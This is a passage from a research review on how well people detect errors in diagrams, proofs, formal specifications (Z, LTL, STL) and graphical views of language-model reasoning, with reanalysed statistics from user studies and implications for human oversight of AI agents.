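Training also matters for business process diagrams. *Making sense of business process descriptions* (Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues, 2012) compared written descriptions with diagrams in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. Readers learned from the written descriptions with or without training, but only trained readers gained much from the diagrams. The payment tree needs little training, but a BPMN diagram of an agent's whole workflow might use dozens of symbols, and an untrained overseer would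 have to guess what some of them mean.

Tables can also work better than diagrams. In *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2017) compared tables and node-link diagrams that showed the threats to a computer system, its weak points and the controls that protect it. They ran two studies, with 69 and 83 participants. People were better at extracting correct information from the tables when the questions were simple, and in some cases when they were complex.

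This was surprising because cognitive fit theory seemed to favour diagrams for questions about how items are related. The researchers suggested that a table can also show simple chains of relations, since one row can hold a threat, the weakness it exploits and the relevant control. The same could apply to an AI system's safety checks. Both studies measured comprehension but did not test whether readers would notice a missing threat.

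In *Effects of Defects in UML Models*, Lange and Chaudron (2006) gave 111 students and 48 practitioners software diagrams containing defects, to test whether readers would notice the faults. The share of readers who detected a defect ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the kind of defect. Some defects also led readers to misunderstand the system without realising that anything was wrong. An average detection rate for the notation would hide this variation and would depend mostly on which defects the experimenters chose. Anyone testing a diagram for AI oversight should report the detection rate for each kind of error separately, and include the kinds that the AI makes.

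### A designed layout for examples of a specification

Alloy's automatic drawings of examples were too cluttered for many of the students Prasad and colleagues studied. The same researchers created Cope and Drag, a small language for adding layout rules to these drawings. A rule can require, for example, that one item appear to the left of another or that related items share a box. The researchers first reported their experiments with the language in 2024, and the published version is Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), *Lightweight Diagramming for Lightweight Formal Methods*.

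In the comprehension test, 38 people with programming skills each answered questions about two scenarios, one shown as an automatic drawing and the other as a drawing with a layout rule.

| Scenario | Layout rule | Correct with automatic drawing | Correct with designed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles in a card game | Arrange in a circle | 28% | 36% |
| Positions of subway stations | Place by direction | 31% | 56% |
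| Fruit in baskets | Group in boxes | 69% | 74% |
| All answers | | 48.04% | 62.75% |

Time on the tasks was about the same overall. The largest gain was for the subway, where the questions were about the relative positions of stations and the designed layout put the stations in those positions. This gain is unsurprising, but it shows how much a layout that suits the question can help.

The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence for it may be weaker than the test implies. The percentages correspond to 64 and 49 correct answers out of 102 each, and the published test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 204 answers as independent. Those answers came from only 38 people, and one person's answers about the same drawing are likely to be related. The experiment also compared two kinds of diagram, so it provides no evidence that diagrams work better than text.

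Another 30 people saw the fruit scenario with or without pictures of the fruit. Those with pictures got 86.67% of answers right, against 73.33% for the others, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. There was stronger evidence that people liked the pictures, since participants ranked the version with pictures first and the automatic drawing last.

The fault-detection test used examples that most people could judge without training. Forty new participants saw a tic-tac-toe board and a human face, one drawn automatically and the other with designed layout rules. They first judged a valid example of each and then a faulty one. The faulty board's nine squares did not form a grid, and the faulty face had an eyebrow level with the eyes.

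Among participants who gave a definite verdict, 25 of the 35 who saw the designed layout (71.43%) identified the faulty example and correctly explained the fault, compared with 16 of the 37 who saw the automatic drawing (43.24%). These figures exclude participants who said they were unsure. If they are counted as having missed the fault, the figures become 25 of 40 and 16 of 40, and the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 in the paper. Whether they should count as misses depends on the job, because an unsure overseer might investigate further or might approve the payment.

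The paper does not give the share of valid examples that participants rejected, so readers cannot calculate d′ or rule out that the designed layout made participants readier to object. Requiring a correct explanation strengthens the result by making lucky guesses less likely. But the faults were all in the arrangement of familiar objects, which the layout rules showed directly. An overseer looking at an unfamiliar AI system may not already know what a correct example looks like.

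### Pictures that hide the fault

A custom diagram, made for a particular subject, can hide an error that a plain automatic one would show. Prasad and colleagues found this in two visualisations by experts in formal modelling. One was for the dining philosophers, a textbook puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table and share the forks between them. There should be as many forks as philosophers, but a specification can easily omit this requirement. When an example had five philosophers and six forks, the custom diagram showed only five forks. The automatic one showed all six, though the extra fork did not stand out.

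The other visualisation drew binary search trees, in which each item has a left and a right branch. In the faulty example, both branches led to the same item, so it was not a tree, but the picture still showed a normal one. In both cases, the programmer had written drawing instructions that assumed a correct example, so a reader could inspect every part of the picture and never see the fault.

Cope and Drag starts from the automatic drawing and adds layout rules without removing information. In the example with the extra fork, it showed all six forks around the table. In the example with the false tree, the rules required an item to be both to the left and to the right of the item above it, so the software displayed an error message. Prasad and colleagues also tried Penrose, another diagramming tool, on two sets that had to both overlap and be completely separate, and it still drew a picture.

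The same could happen with a dashboard for the invoice agent. If its designer assumed one payment per invoice and gave each invoice a single "paid" box, two payments would look the same as one. The single box would make the dashboard clearer, but it would leave out information the overseer needed. Prasad and colleagues point out that authors can add checks for mistakes they foresee, but not for mistakes they have never considered.

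### Proofs written for human readers

Mathematicians also depend on readers to find mistakes in arguments that no machine has checked. In 1983, Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the main idea first and the details of each part below it. This should help readers see what each part is for, but it can separate a claim from the details that justify it.

Fuller, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2011) tested structured proofs on mathematics students in *Comprehending Leron's structured proofs*. The format helped students recognise a good summary of a proof, but they found no clear improvement in other aspects of comprehension, such as understanding how individual steps were justified. An overseer needs both kinds of understanding, because a summary helps them judge whether the argument addresses the right question, and a single unjustified step can make the whole proof invalid.

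In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) tested "e-Proofs", which add animations and a spoken commentary to a written proof to direct attention to the logical connections between lines. Students who studied an e-Proof did about as well on an immediate test as students who studied ordinary text, but remembered less later. In a second study, the researchers tracked students' eye movements and found that e-Proof readers put less effort into the proof when they were not listening to the commentary.

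The e-Proofs guided students to real connections, so the experiments did not measure error detection. But the experiments do raise a problem for tools that highlight the important parts of an AI's argument. If people put less effort into the parts that aren't highlighted, they may miss errors there, and an AI system is unlikely to highlight a mistake it has failed to recognise.

Students often accept invalid proofs even without such guidance. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to judge four arguments, only one of them a valid proof, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Fewer than half of the students' first judgements were correct, although rejecting every argument would have scored 75%, so they must have accepted more than a third of the invalid arguments. After they reread the arguments and answered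 an interviewer's questions about them, about four-fifths of their judgements were correct.

One of the invalid arguments proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. A reader could check every step, find no mistake, and approve a proof of the wrong statement. Colouring the steps or drawing arrows between them would not help unless the reader also compared the conclusion with the theorem.

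For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. A notation that turns more of an argument into formulas could therefore draw inexperienced readers towards the symbols and away from the connections between the lines.

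These studies used short arguments on elementary mathematics, most of them written by people for teaching or by students who made honest mistakes. If developers train an AI system to produce proofs that human readers accept, its remaining errors may be mostly ones that readers tend to miss. The rate at which readers catch ordinary student mistakes could then be much higher than the rate at which they would catch the AI's errors.

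Experts do not always agree on what counts as an error. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians read a short argument from undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when they saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Researchers using an argument like this would have to settle on a standard of proof before they could count a verdict as a hit or a false alarm.

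## Experiments on reading formal specifications

Someone checking a proof can compare its conclusion with the theorem, but an overseer validating a formal specification can compare it only with their own idea of what the system should do. The specification may also allow more behaviours than anyone could review. Researchers have tested how well people read several formal languages. The two experiments closest to AI oversight used signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what a changing quantity must do within given time intervals.

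### A specification that permits a loss

STL formulas combine conditions on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the guard is at least 2", with operators for time. G[0,10] before a condition means that the condition must hold at every step from 0 to 10. F[0,30] means that it must hold at one or more steps from 0 to 30. G stands for "globally" and F for "finally", as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

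Suppose a robot must reach a flag within 30 steps and never come within one space of a guard, even diagonally. At each step it can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. Somebody writes this specification, in which a diagonal neighbour is at distance 1:

```
F[0,30](distance to flag < 1)  ∧  G[0,10](distance to guard ≥ 2)
```

In the maps below, R is the robot's starting square, X is the guard and * is the flag. Each o is a square on the robot's path, and each ! is a square on the path that is too close to the guard.

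```
Path A
. . . . . . . . . . . . X . . .
R . . . . . . . . . . . . . . *
o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o o

Path B
. . . . . . . . . . . . X . . .
R o o o o o o o o o o ! ! ! o *
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

On path A, the robot moves down a row, goes along it and comes up to the flag at step 17. It stays at least two spaces from the guard, so it wins. On path B, it is still two spaces from the guard at step 10, when the restriction ends. It then passes the guard at steps 11, 12 and 13, and loses.

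Both paths satisfy the formula, but path B loses. The specification is therefore invalid, because a valid one requires every path that satisfies it to win. A reader could easily approve it, though, because the formula mentions the flag and the guard, the numbers look sensible, and anyone who traces path A will find that it satisfies the formula and wins. To find the fault, the reader has to look for a path that satisfies the formula and loses. Changing the 10 to 30 would fix the specification.

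### Trained readers of Z

Before anyone tested people on STL, psychologists and computer scientists had tested them on Z, a specification language based on logic and set theory. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who had training in logic and had used Z for more than four years on average, and reported the results in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*. Participants read short specifications and chose which of four conclusions followed from each.

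In one specification of a nuclear reactor, the status report would not be "OK" if the cooler's temperature was above the maximum. Participants learned that the report was not "OK" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because something else could have caused the report, but it is tempting to conclude that the temperature was too high.

This experiment tested "if … then" rules. Participants were right 98% of the time when they only had to apply a rule directly. For the other three types of inference, average accuracy was between 73% and 85%, though the paper's figures and discussion are inconsistent about which type was hardest. Participants with more experience of Z did better. Those who saw realistic subjects such as the reactor scored 90%, and those who saw abstract shapes and colours scored 79%, but the abstract group did better on many tasks in the other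 experiments.

Participants made many of the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team could overlook such errors in peer review. Having two overseers check each specification would likewise add little protection if both misread the formula in the same way.

The form of a rule mattered too. In one example, a missile system has the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss". The system reports a hit, so the position must be the target. A statistical model fitted to the experiment's results predicted that an expert would draw this conclusion 96% of the time, but that a novice would do so only about 60% of the time if single letters replaced the meaningful names. With the rule rewritten as "if the report is a hit, the position is the target" and the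 names restored, the predictions rose to over 99% for the expert and 97% for the novice. The model explained only 18% of the variation in people's answers, but its predictions suggest that an author can make a formula much easier to check by writing it in the direction readers will use it.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) were more optimistic in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. They tested 25 students who had about two months of training in Z.

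| What the students had to understand | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| "If … then" rules | 79% |
| Incomplete operations | 63% |

Students handled a single "if … then" rule well (83%) but did worse when one such rule contained another (66%). Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that people can learn to understand specifications with modest training and that Vinter's findings do not necessarily hold.

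The incomplete operations are the most relevant to oversight. In Z, an operation that doesn't mention a value may leave it free to change, whereas in a programming language the value would stay the same. The researchers think that students read the specifications as if they were programs. An overseer who read a specification for the invoice agent this way might see an "approve" operation that never mentions the amount and assume, without noticing the gap, that approval can't alter it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise specification authors to cover every case explicitly.

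### Missing words in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older relative of STL. It has "always" and "eventually" without numerical time limits, as well as "next" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-year study of what people misunderstand about LTL. Before the study, two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

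Ninety students on a university logic course took part first, and the researchers used their answers to design the questions for three more groups. Participants translated between formulas and English, in both directions.

| Group | Wrong, LTL to English | Wrong, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

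People were better at reading formulas than at writing them. That sounds reassuring for overseers, who mostly read, but some reading errors could hide the errors that authors make. The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose someone wants the invoice agent to hold any payment that has no matching order, and writes:

```
¬matched → hold
```

An LTL formula applies only at the first moment unless it has a G ("always") in front, which makes it apply at every later moment too. When people translated formulas into English, their mistakes over "always" and "eventually" more often involved adding the word than overlooking it. A reviewer could therefore read in the "always" that the author forgot, and both would agree that the formula is correct.

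The students also had trouble with "until". In LTL, "hold until approved" requires the approval to come eventually, and about half of the 57 students missed this kind of requirement. In ordinary English, "hold the payment until the manager approves it" does not promise that the manager will approve.

Under another formula, whenever a red light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the one after. Several people wrote that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, just as an agent that never pays satisfies the invoice rule. Greenman and colleagues suspected a kind of confirmation bias, and suggested that people might avoid the mistake if they had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

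### Validating a robot's rules

The experiments with Z and LTL all involved people with some training and mostly tested whether they understood a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked whether people could use a specification to decide if a robot would always do its job. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and others from formal methods research groups.

The participants learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag, read explanations of STL, and practised with feedback. Each person then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from a pool of 60, and had three possible answers:

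- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and loses.

The robot specification above belongs in the last group. If its formula instead required the robot to reach the flag by step 10, no plan could satisfy it, because the flag is 15 steps away.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. This was better than the 33% expected from random guessing, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

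Each specification appeared in one of three formats. The formula for the robot would look like this in indented English:

```
Both of these hold:
    at some time from step 0 to step 30:
        the distance to the flag is less than 1
    always from step 0 to step 10:
        the distance to the guard is at least 2
```

As a decision tree:

```
At the flag at some time from step 0 to step 30?
├─ no  → plan not allowed
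└─ yes → Always 2 or more from the guard, steps 0 to 10?
         ├─ no  → plan not allowed
         └─ yes → plan allowed
```

The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English, while some found the tree the easiest format and others found it the hardest. The result makes sense for a fault like the robot's. The English removes the need to remember what G and F mean, and the tree separates the two conditions, but neither makes it easier to imagine what the robot might do at step 11.

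Complexity, which Siu and colleagues measured by the number of symbols and the depth of nesting, also had no significant effect. But all the specifications were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

### Affirmation bias

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

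They offer two explanations. People may find positive statements easier to process than negative ones, and so lean towards answering "valid". Or they may stop looking as soon as they find one winning plan, as the reader who traces path A would. The two explanations lead to different remedies. If people are too ready to approve, a warning or a penalty for missed faults might help. If they want to find the losing plan but don't know how to search for it, a warning would only make them reject more specifications, including good ones.

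In terms of signal detection, affirmation bias could reflect a high threshold for reporting a fault, low sensitivity to this kind of fault, or both. The accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Participants who recognised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason scored no points, although an overseer who did the same at work would have stopped the robot. The hit rate may therefore have been higher than the accuracy on invalid specifications.

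Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the part of Greenman's data in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied an LTL formula. These participants had only one sequence to consider and two possible answers, and they did better overall. With one exception, groups were right significantly more often than wrong, both when the sequence satisfied the formula and when it did not. The exception involved sequences that did not satisfy the formula, which fits an affirmation bias but is weaker evidence than the capture-the-flag results.

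### Confident experts

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and their scores varied widely. Experts often work with specifications without checking them by hand, so this task may have been new to them too.

After each answer, participants rated their confidence. The 49 who were less familiar with formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who were more familiar were highly confident either way, with no significant difference. A small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 13, but it would be of little use to a manager deciding which of an expert's approvals to recheck based on the expert's confidence.

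### Claims of interpretability

Many researchers describe specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, meaning that people can understand them. Siu and colleagues searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. The search used only one database and one set of keywords, but the result suggests that such tests were rare.

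*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim. It presents a method that learns STL formulas from wireless network data and describes the results as "human-readable specifications that network operators can validate, understand, and act upon". Its experiments tested how well the formulas matched simulated and measured network data, not whether an operator would notice a bad one.

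Studies that involve people may only ask for their opinions. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated specifications of program functions from 1 to 5 on how well they helped readers understand the program and captured what it was meant to do. Ratings for specifications written by an AI tool did not differ significantly from those for the reference specifications. The tool's specifications may have been just as good, but readers who could not tell a good specification from a subtly wrong one would also have rated them alike. Including specifications with known faults would show whether readers could tell the difference.

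### Making people show their work

Greenman and colleagues had suggested asking readers for examples. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that included Siu tested a similar idea in a follow-up, also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They gave 55 people a game with the same rules as the robot example. Each person judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid".

A control group just gave their answers, while two other groups first had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, the software rejected any path that didn't satisfy the specification.

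| Condition | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance (50%), with an overall average accuracy of 65%. Drawing paths took about twice as long, but the differences in accuracy were not significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each group had only 13 to 15 members after the researchers excluded four people who had thought aloud and eight who had given up. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the effect of drawing paths with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16. Excluding the people who gave up may also have made the control group look better than it was. Four of its 17 members had given up, compared with one of the 16 people who received feedback, and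 those four might have scored badly.

The paths people drew partly explain why drawing them did not help more. Among people who received no feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, sometimes by a single step and sometimes because the person had ignored part of it. People who drew paths that satisfied the specification were more likely to judge it correctly when it was valid, but less likely to do so when it was invalid.

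The task itself explains part of this pattern. Nobody can draw a losing path that satisfies a valid specification, so anyone who wrongly rejects one must have drawn a path that violates it. But three winning paths can all satisfy an invalid specification. In the robot example, someone could draw path A and two small variations, confirm that all three satisfy the formula, and approve a specification that lets the robot walk past the guard. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may focus people too narrowly on a few possibilities.

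Some participants found a better strategy. "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged," one wrote. If that was impossible, the participant then considered whether the robot could fail to reach the flag in time. In the robot example, this strategy leads directly to path B.

Feedback seemed to make the task more pleasant. Of the fourteen people who said they were confused or frustrated, only one had received feedback, while eight had drawn paths without it. Yet the group with feedback was only one point more accurate. Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy than in the earlier experiment, since it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any condition. People with more experience of science and engineering were more confident, and this link was stronger for wrong answers.

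### Comparing 45% with 65%

The experiments differed in several ways, so the two averages are not good evidence that people had become much better at the task by 2024.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
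| Validity predicted correctness | Yes | No |

If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, the average scores would mean that they knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and 30% in 2024. That is a smaller improvement than the raw scores suggest. The assumption is crude, because people in the 2023 experiment leaned towards answering "valid".

In the 2024 experiment, a specification's validity no longer predicted whether people judged it correctly, so the affirmation bias did not clearly recur. This may be because two of the three groups had to think about specific paths before they answered, or because the introduction included videos and showed the different ways to lose. The bias may also have been present but too small to detect with about 430 judgements, compared with 1,860 in 2023. No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment, so it is uncertain how common the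 bias is among people who validate specifications.

### Novices, toy games and a missing comparison

Most participants in both STL experiments were new to formal methods, and all of them were new to the task and had a single session to learn it. Much of the evidence that active learning works comes from courses that last a semester or longer, and Vinter's results suggest that years of practice help. A company that trained its overseers for months might see much better results. But the novices' scores are relevant to the many people who will oversee AI systems without such training.

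Both games were also simple, with guards that never moved and a clear definition of winning. This made it possible to score the answers, but it left participants without the subject knowledge that overseers often have. An accountant, for example, may know from experience that suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice, and may check a payment rule for that. Participants also had little to lose, since they earned a small bonus for each correct answer and faced no penalty for approving a robot that would fail.

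Another difficulty is that software could have found the losing paths itself, because the definition of winning, "reach the flag within 30 steps and stay away from the guard", is clear and easy to express in a formula. Hurley and colleagues asked people to treat it as though it could not be formalised, so that it could stand in for vaguer aims such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People would have to check an aim like that themselves, but they might disagree about what counts as a failure.

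Neither experiment compared formal specifications with ordinary prose. The indented English that Siu and colleagues used was a line-by-line translation of the formula. The results therefore show that people validated these specifications poorly, but not that the formal notation caused this. Readers might have done just as badly with a prose paragraph in which the robot had to reach the flag within 30 steps and keep away from the guard for the first ten. The experiments do contradict the assumption that people can check a specification because its meaning is exact. Siu told MIT News that researchers had confused precise meaning with being easy for humans to interpret.

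### Showing what a specification allows

Since people struggle to imagine the behaviour that a formula permits, several researchers have proposed having software show it to them. A timeline is one option. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws LTL formulas in this way, for engineers who cannot judge whether an AI-written formula matches their requirement. A similar picture of the robot's specification might look like this:

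```
step              0         10        20        30
reach the flag    |~~~~~~~~~ at some time ~~~~~~~~|
avoid the guard   |= always |
```

The gap after step 10 is much easier to notice in the timeline than in the formula. But a timeline can only show conditions that someone has written. If the author had forgotten the guard entirely, the timeline would have one complete row and no visible gap.

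In the same paper, language models write a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to part of the formula. This could help readers understand the symbols. However, if a model mistakenly writes 10 instead of 30 in a formula that should mean "always, up to step 30", its explanation might well still give 30. The overseer would then read an explanation that matches the requirement but not the formula.

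Hurley and colleagues suggested that software could find and show people a varied set of edge cases, behaviours that only just meet the specification. STL makes this possible because its robustness measure gives the margin by which a path satisfies a formula. On path B, the robot is exactly two spaces from the guard at step 10, the minimum allowed, so the margin is zero. On path A, it stays at least three spaces away during those ten steps. A search for paths with small margins could therefore find path B, and an overseer would see the robot walk past the guard.

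The search for edge cases could also miss the problem, because edge cases show what happens near the limits the author wrote down, and the error may lie in something the formula does not limit at all. For example, the robot might wait at its starting square for ten steps and then walk directly past the guard to the flag. It would lose even though it satisfied the formula by a wide margin.

Siu and colleagues also suggested showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with concrete examples in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, uses a language model to generate formal versions of a request, typically about four. It then finds cases where the versions disagree and shows those cases to the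 user.

For the robot, one version might keep it away from the guard for 10 steps and another for 30. Path B satisfies only the 10-step version, so the tool would show path B and ask whether it is acceptable. Answering no would count as a vote against that version, without the user having to read it. PICK drops a version after two votes against it, so that one mistaken answer can't eliminate it, and a version needs at least one vote in favour to win. If none survives, the user learns that either the model misunderstood the request or their own answers were inconsistent.

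Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with three formal languages. Two were access-control policies, which state who may use which data, and regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. For these, people chose correctly significantly more often with PICK than when they inspected the formal versions directly. The third was LTL, where novices who used PICK did as well as participants with training in the area. These results agree with Lahiri's small study, in which judging examples also helped developers.

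The improvement came from asking people to read less of the formal notation. Software compared the formulas, and people made the decisions that depended on what they wanted. This works only for languages in which software can calculate where two formulas differ, and only when the resulting cases are small enough to judge at a glance. It also depends on which versions the language model produces. If they all allow an invoice to be paid twice, comparing them will not produce a double payment for the user to judge.

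## Experiments on AI reasoning shown as graphs and code

PICK helped people by removing the need to deal with formulas. Other researchers have added notation, presenting a language model's written reasoning as a graph, pseudo-code or a timeline to make it easier for people to check. In one of these experiments, researchers planted errors in worked solutions and counted how many of the errors people found, which was rarely done in the flowchart studies.

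### Four versions of a school mathematics solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four ways of showing the solution to a school word problem. One of their problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The answer is 50. Suppose an AI system gets the length wrong. In plain text, its solution might read:

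```
The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet. The length
is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, and 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet. The area is
therefore 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.
```

As pseudo-code:

```
width_in  = 10 * 6                  # 60
length_in = 20 * 6                  # 120
width_ft  = width_in / 12           # 5
length_ft = length_in / 10          # 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft    # 60
```

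As a graph:

```
10 tiles × 6 in ──→  60 in ── ÷ 12 ──→  5 ft ──┐

├─ × ─→ 60 sq ft
20 tiles × 6 in ──→ 120 in ── ÷ 10 ──→ 12 ft ──┘
```

The length should be divided by 12, like the width. The pseudo-code and the graph put the two conversions next to each other, so the 10 is easier to spot. The fourth format, stepwise text, kept the sentences but showed them one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth.

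Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and randomly assigned each to one format. They excluded four people who answered suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 125. Each person judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. Anyone who answered "incorrect" also had to say which step was wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a number that did not match the question.

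| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate with all three new formats than with plain text on both measures, though the differences for stepwise text were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). According to the abstract, people also responded faster with the new formats, but no two formats differed significantly in response time.

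Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12, for their overall comparisons of judgements, located steps and times. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the figures are probably copying errors. The main findings are based on the comparisons between plain text and each new format, which do have different values for the two accuracy measures.

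### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A participant who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than any of the four groups. With so few correct solutions, the score depends mostly on how many wrong ones people flagged:

accuracy = 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F)

The false alarm rate, F, must lie between 0 and 1. The hit rate, H, was therefore between 71% and 82% with plain text, and between 84% and 95% with the graph. So people with the graph did flag more of the wrong solutions, whatever they did with the correct ones. But they may also have been readier to object to everything. These invented rates would produce the published scores with no difference in sensitivity:

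| | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 73.9% | 90.1% |
| False alarm rate F | 30% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| d′ | 1.16 | 1.16 |

In a workplace where one solution in twenty is wrong, readers like the invented graph group would catch most of the errors but reject more than half of the correct solutions. However, each person saw only one correct solution. If the groups were about equal in size, each format's false alarm rate comes from about 31 answers and could easily be off by 15 points, so the real rates may have been much closer together.

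The figures for locating the faulty step are better evidence. Every solution had at least four steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. If the graph had raised the hit rate by 25 points, the most that the published scores allow, and all the extra flags were guesses, the share of faulty steps located would have risen by about 6 points. It rose by 19. It is unclear from the description whether these percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only those that people flagged. If they cover only the flagged ones, extra guesses would probably have lowered the figure.

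Part of the gain could still come from readers being more willing to object. Someone who half suspects step 3, and would normally let it pass, can name it once they are more willing to object. Some plain-text readers may also have found the mistake but given the wrong step number, which is harder to do when the screen shows one step at a time.

### Colours, summaries and panels

The three new formats differed from plain text in more than their notation. Unlike the plain text, they all showed the problem and the solution in separate panels, listed the key numbers in a short summary, gave each quantity its own colour, and had playback controls.

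Any of these features could have helped. If a solution to the bathroom problem used 8-inch tiles and the summary said 6 inches, a reader could catch the error by comparing the two, whether the solution was a paragraph or a graph. The three new formats did not differ significantly from each other, so the results do not show that the graph caused the gain. However, the experiment was too small to show that the three formats were equally good, and the graph may have a real advantage of a few points. A fairer test would give the plain text the same panels, summary and colours.

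Colour can also make people more likely to accept an answer. Zhou and colleagues borrowed matching colours from *HoT* (2025), in which Tin Nguyen and colleagues highlighted facts in a question and the places where a model's reasoning used them. People who saw the highlights took nearly 25% less time to judge an answer. They judged correct answers more accurately, but the highlights also tended to make them believe answers were correct. If the colours had the same effect on Zhou's students, some other feature must have outweighed it.

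The planted errors could have tested the prediction that a diagram mainly helps people find broken or missing connections, such as a missing step, rather than other errors, such as a miscalculation. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine kinds of error, and took this as a sign that the benefit applies to all of them. But each comparison had only about 31 answers per format, too few to tell a general benefit from one limited to a few kinds of error.

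The students could also have solved these problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues rightly argue that checking is a separate skill from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. Still, a student who doubts a step in the bathroom problem can redo the sum in seconds, while an overseer may lack the knowledge to work through a doubtful step in an AI system's legal or scientific argument, and a clear layout won't provide that knowledge.

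### ReasonDiag, a graph with its own error checker

A school problem takes about six steps, but a reasoning trace can have more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that looks for errors in long traces before drawing them. In their example, somebody asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that the launch was in 1992, when it was really in 1990, and subtracts. ReasonDiag processes the trace in five stages:

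1. It splits the trace into sentences. A language model labels the role of each one, such as planning, recalling a fact or computing, and sets aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. For each remaining sentence, the language model lists the earlier sentences that it relies on. The subtraction relies on the launch year.
3. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about each claim. If the sources conflict or the tool finds none, ReasonDiag marks the sentence as an error, so that fewer errors slip through.
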